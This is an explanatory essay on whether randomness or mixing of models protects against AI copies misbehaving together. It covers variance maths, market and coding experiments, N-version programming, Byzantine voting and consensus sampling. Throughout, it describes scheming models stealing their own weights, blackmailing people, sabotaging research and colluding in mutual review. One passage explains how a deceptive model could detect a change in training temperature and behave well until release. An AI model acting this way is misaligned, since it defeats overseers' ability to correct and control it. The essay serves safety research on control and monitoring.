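| | *p* is always 1% | *p* depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Average number acting | 10 | 10 |
| First term of the variance | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| Second term | 0 | 8,001 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 89 |
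| Chance that at least 500 act | Practically zero | 1% |

Every copy in the right-hand column has its own seed, but mass action is as likely as it was with one shared draw. In the voting formula, the correlation *ρ* between two copies is Var(*p*) divided by *E*[*p*](1 − *E*[*p*]), which is 0.81 here, so the thousand copies are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Many things could raise *p* for all the copies at once, such as a document they all read, a software update that blocks the permitted way of doing a task, or a date they have learned to treat as a signal. Training could also raise it. Redwood Research suggests that teaching models to work with subagents (helper agents they launch) can make them inclined to coordinate without permission.

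Testers can easily miss the rare situations in which 900 copies act. If they try 100 situations at random, there is a 37% chance that none is of this kind. Butler and Finelli of NASA made a related point in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

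Shared information can influence every copy at once. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which the trading agents were all copies of one model and the asset's true value changed twice in 100 rounds. When the agents read a mixture of ordinary market comments, every order they placed pushed the price towards the true value. When every agent instead read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, the share of orders in the right direction fell to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model, and the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. Replacing more of the market's random traders with copies made the price more accurate when the copies had good information and less accurate when they had the false comments, so acting alike was harmful only when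 the shared information was wrong.

Ross and colleagues also compared seven models across 64 trading scenarios, using the part of each model's behaviour that the gap between price and value didn't explain. If these residuals were independent across models, the variance of their average would approach zero as more models were added. The researchers instead estimated that it would not fall below 0.010, about half the variance for a single model. They had already removed much of the sampling noise by averaging five samples from each model in each scenario.

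No known study has directly tested whether randomizing copies protects against coordinated misconduct. Such a test would put many copies in each of many tempting situations, vary the seeds and the temperature, and measure the size of the two terms. The market experiment and the coding experiments measured mistakes, and deliberate misconduct could depend more or less on the situation than mistakes do.

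### What a higher temperature would do

Unlike the seed, temperature changes *p*. In the example, a *p* of 0.9 corresponds to a preference of about 2.2 logits for acting, and a *p* of 0.001 to about 6.9 logits against it. The values below assume that the whole decision rests on one token with two options.

| Copies acting, out of 1,000 | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the rare situations | 1,000 | 988 | 900 | 750 |
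| In ordinary situations | 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 31 |
| Average over all situations | 10 | 9.9 | 10 | 38 |

Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 leaves 750 copies acting in the rare situations, still enough for an act that needs hundreds. It also makes isolated misconduct 31 times as common in ordinary situations. Even an extremely high temperature would only make the two options equally likely, so about 500 copies would act every time. Real decisions involve more than one token, but the highest usable temperature also did little to separate copies in the naming experiments.

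A high temperature also makes copies less reliable. Suppose an agent has to take the right action at each of 100 steps and prefers it by 6.9 logits every time. It gets all 100 right 90% of the time at *T* = 1, but only 4% at *T* = 2. Real agents can notice some mistakes and recover, so the loss would usually be smaller.

Randomness can also make an incident harder to reconstruct. Even with private seeds, investigators can replay a run exactly if the developer records each copy's seed, context and tool results, and runs the model with batch-invariant computation. Without those records, they have to rerun the model until the act happens again. If the act has a probability of 0.001 per run, they need about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

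### Harms that need one copy and harms that need many

A *scheming* model secretly works towards goals its developers would reject. An earlier version of the essay, *The Case for Mixed Deployment* (2025), lists harms that one such model could do alone: copying its own weights to an outside server, leaking secrets, blackmailing someone, planting a security flaw or corrupting the data used to train later models. Randomness doesn't protect against these harms, and it makes them more likely if it raises the chance that at least one copy acts.

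Other harms require many copies to misbehave. Copies that review each other's work could all approve the same dangerous change, or so many could misbehave at once that the people in charge couldn't respond in time. Sabotage of research may fall in between, since according to the essay, corrupting 5% of the work might be enough for some projects.

*Ensuring Safety in Mixed Deployment* gives the chance of catastrophe as *c* × *x*^*η*, where *x* is the share of models that are scheming, *c* is the chance of catastrophe if all of them scheme, and *η* (eta) determines how the danger grows with *x*. Most of the danger comes from having a large share of schemers when *η* is above 1, but a few schemers bring most of it when *η* is below 1.

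The essay then supposes that training produces a scheming model with probability *q*, and that each deployed model independently turns out the opposite way with probability *ε*. With many models, the chance of catastrophe is

$$q\,c\,(1-\varepsilon)^{\eta} + (1-q)\,c\,\varepsilon^{\eta}$$

The next table gives the results for *q* = 10% and *c* = 1.

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
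| η = 3 | 10% | 7.4% | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| η = 1 | 10% | 18% | 30% | 50% |
| η = 0.5 | 10% | 38% | 54% | 71% |

Variation helps only in the first row, and only up to a point, with the best value of *ε* at exactly 0.25. It makes some models behave well when training has gone wrong, but it also makes some misbehave when training has gone right.

The essay argues that *η* is probably above 1, because an honest minority could do a lot to stop a scheming majority. Honest models could report the others, point out hidden flaws in their code, or show in tests what abilities they were concealing. This supports mixing different models much more than it supports adding noise to one. A copy that behaves well by chance has the same inclinations as the copies that misbehave, so there is no reason to expect it to report them. In the Hugging Face incident, a few agents considered alerting a human, but none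 did.

Even mixing different models may not be safer. In a comment on *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, one reader considered copies of a single model with a 50% chance of all being misaligned. If they are, they succeed in stealing their own weights 30% of the time, so the overall risk is 15%. Splitting the actions evenly between an aligned model and a misaligned one is better only if it brings the risk below 15%. The reader expected that halving the misaligned model's opportunities would hardly matter and that using the aligned model as a monitor would help more, but wasn't sure monitoring would halve the risk. The reader still favoured mixing models because developers can let the one they trust most act and have the other check it.

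The earlier essay also works through an example with ten types of model, one of which seems more trustworthy than the rest. When most of the danger comes from a large share of schemers, the best mixture lowers the chance of catastrophe from 26% to about 20%. No mixture could lower it below 20%, because the example assumes a 20% chance that all ten types scheme, in which case mixing them can't help.

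### When isolated acts give a warning

Occasional isolated acts can reveal a problem before many copies act together. Suppose the 1,000 copies in the two-situation example face one situation a day, and people notice one isolated act in ten. About one copy acts on an ordinary day, so there is a 95% chance that someone notices within 30 such days, and about a 90% chance that someone notices before the first day on which 900 copies act. If the copies shared one draw each day, usually none of them would act, so there would be nothing to notice.

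An isolated act by one copy is a useful warning only if it does limited harm and leaves visible traces. People must also treat it as evidence about the weights that all the copies share, rather than as a fault in one session that a restart will fix. The isolated acts must also come from the same inclination as the mass action. If copies act only when they see a particular public signal, there will be no isolated acts beforehand.

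Developers can look for such warnings in tests, where a harmful act hurts no one. They could run thousands of copies, or raise the temperature to make rare acts more frequent, while leaving deployed copies at their normal temperature.

### Changing the temperature during training

Temperature also features in a different safety argument, about training a single model. A deceptive model might behave well in training only so that its developers release it with its real goals intact. To protect those goals, it would have to choose actions that steer its own training.

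In the argument's simplified setting, a model assigns each possible outcome a value *V* and picks an outcome with probability proportional to exp(*βV*), where *β* (beta) is one divided by the temperature. Its forecast is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a deceptive model values release with one change to its weights at 1 and release with a different change at 0. At *β* = 1, it picks the first with probability *e*/(1 + *e*), so its forecast is 0.73. If the developers then double the temperature, *β* falls to 0.5 and the true average is 0.62.

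The model's forecast is now too optimistic, and no single set of values can be consistent at both temperatures. The argument's proponent conjectures that, over many rounds of training, a deceptive model would preserve its goals poorly, so training would weaken the parts of it that try to preserve them. The proponent thinks a model that cares about the training tasks themselves would avoid the contradiction.

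A critic objected that the model could detect a rise in temperature because its record of past choices would contain more unlikely ones. A deceptive model could therefore behave well at both temperatures and pursue its own goals after release. The critic added that useful plans also depend on long runs of good choices, so a temperature high enough to spoil deceptive plans could spoil useful ones too.

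The proponent replied that small errors wouldn't help the model, because even if its forecast of 0.73 were off by 0.1, it would still be above 0.62. The critic worried that the errors would be largest in situations that rarely came up at the first temperature, because training had seldom corrected the model there. The proponent accepted that a model already scheming might partly escape, and described the argument as a proof about a toy model that might not carry over to real ones. The argument doesn't address whether copies act together, since a change of temperature affects all copies in the same way.

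### Programs written separately

Engineers have long tried to protect systems against shared mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the output most of them agree on. This works best when the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

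Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each version on a million random tests. Six versions never failed, and the rest each passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the same tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the versions had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed.

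The students worked separately, but some misunderstood the same things. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson concluded that relying on chance to produce diversity may not be effective. They noted that hardware designers look for common failures and deliberately change their designs to avoid them. They also stressed that they had tested only one small program, and that N-version programming could still be useful, though less reliable than independence would predict. Supporters of the method disputed the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

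Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. In 429 of a million tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common error was to draw a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

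Voting still cut failures from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three. One very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and in a group, the other two outvote it whenever they are both right. The worst groups failed 419 tests, probably because at least two of their members had the same error. Ron and colleagues made only one program with each combination, so their results don't show how much variety sampling adds.

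Copies of one model gain less from voting than different models do. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems at a temperature of 0.6. Groups of five programs from one model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would allow, while groups that mixed models achieved 44%. The one-model groups also varied in programming language and prompt wording, so copies that differ only in their seeds might gain even less.

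Asking the models for unconventional solutions barely changed which tests the programs failed. Programs from one model also failed together more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, than on ordinary ones. If misconduct follows the same pattern, copies will be most alike in unusual situations, where their developers have tested them least. But the one-model groups were right slightly more often than the mixed ones (94% versus 91%). A mixture gains more from voting, but it can contain weaker models.

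### Requiring agreement before acting

A developer could require several copies to agree before any of them acts. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes borrowing a method from computer networks. A *Byzantine* fault is one in which a component can misbehave in any way, including by sending conflicting messages to different partners. To tolerate *f* faulty components, a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 components in total, and at least 2*f* + 1 of them must agree on each decision. A group of four models can therefore tolerate one faulty model, and a group of 1,000 can tolerate 333.

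This would easily handle the ten or so copies that act badly when each has a steady 1% chance of doing so, but it would fail in the situations where 900 do. With only four copies, the chance that two or more act badly at once is 0.06% if *p* is always 1%, and about 1% in the two-situation example. deVadoss and Artzt recognize that identical copies could all fail in the same way, and recommend using models with different designs, training data and hardware. They describe an architecture but report no experiments.

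Sampling also makes agreement harder to check. Two copies can word the same decision differently, so the system has to reduce their outputs to a common set of options, such as "approve" and "refuse", before it counts votes. deVadoss and Artzt note that designers of safety-critical systems usually prefer deterministic execution, so that everyone knows what state the system is in at each decision.

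Safeguards can lose most of their value when their failures are correlated. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

*Consensus sampling* works in rounds and has a mathematical guarantee. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) start with *k* models and assume that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which.

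1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models would have written exactly that answer.
3. Divide the average of the *s* lowest probabilities by the average of all *k*, and accept the answer with that probability.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After *R* rounds without success, give no answer.

The chance of a harmful answer is then at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. This is because the random pick and the acceptance step cancel out, so in any round, the chance of producing a particular answer equals the average of the *s* lowest probabilities the models assign to it. This average can't exceed the safe models' own average, however high a probability a bad model assigns to the answer.

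Suppose two of three models each give a harmful answer one time in a million, and the third gives one 90% of the time. Picking a model at random would produce a harmful answer 30% of the time. With *s* = 2 and *R* = 10, consensus sampling would produce one at most one time in 100,000.

The guarantee depends on having safe models that often give the same answers. If each round has probability *Z* of producing an accepted answer, the method gives no answer after *R* rounds with probability (1 − *Z*)^*R*. With ten rounds, that is about 0.1% if *Z* is 0.5, but about 90% if *Z* is 0.01. Different models rarely write exactly the same long text, so *Z* can be very small. The method also requires access to each model's probabilities, and its guarantee covers only one prompt at a time, not harms that arise from several interactions.

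Consensus sampling adds no protection if the models are copies with the same weights, temperature and context. The copies all assign the same probability to every answer, so the method always accepts the first answer it samples. Different models can also share a weakness. Many *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on several models at once. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work less well against these jailbreaks than against a hidden trigger planted in one model.

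### Which differences matter

Tieman and Markou's results give some idea of what kind of difference to look for. Their compression measure predicted which models make the same mistakes, and a modest link remained after they accounted for how capable the models were and how much their answers differed in meaning. The correlation between compression-based difference and shared errors was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), and it was negative on all ten sets of questions. Among pairs that were equally different by the compression measure, those whose answers differed more in meaning shared slightly more errors.

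This is a correlation across 38 models, and it doesn't show that making two models more different would stop them from failing together. The measure is meant to capture differences in the process that generates the text. Two copies that differ only in their seeds share the same process, so they have no diversity of this kind, however much their wording varies.

Training many models from scratch would be extremely expensive, so *Ensuring Safety in Mixed Deployment* recommends giving versions of one base model different further training, written principles or instructions. These versions would still share most of their training, which the essay gives as a reason to expect correlated failures.
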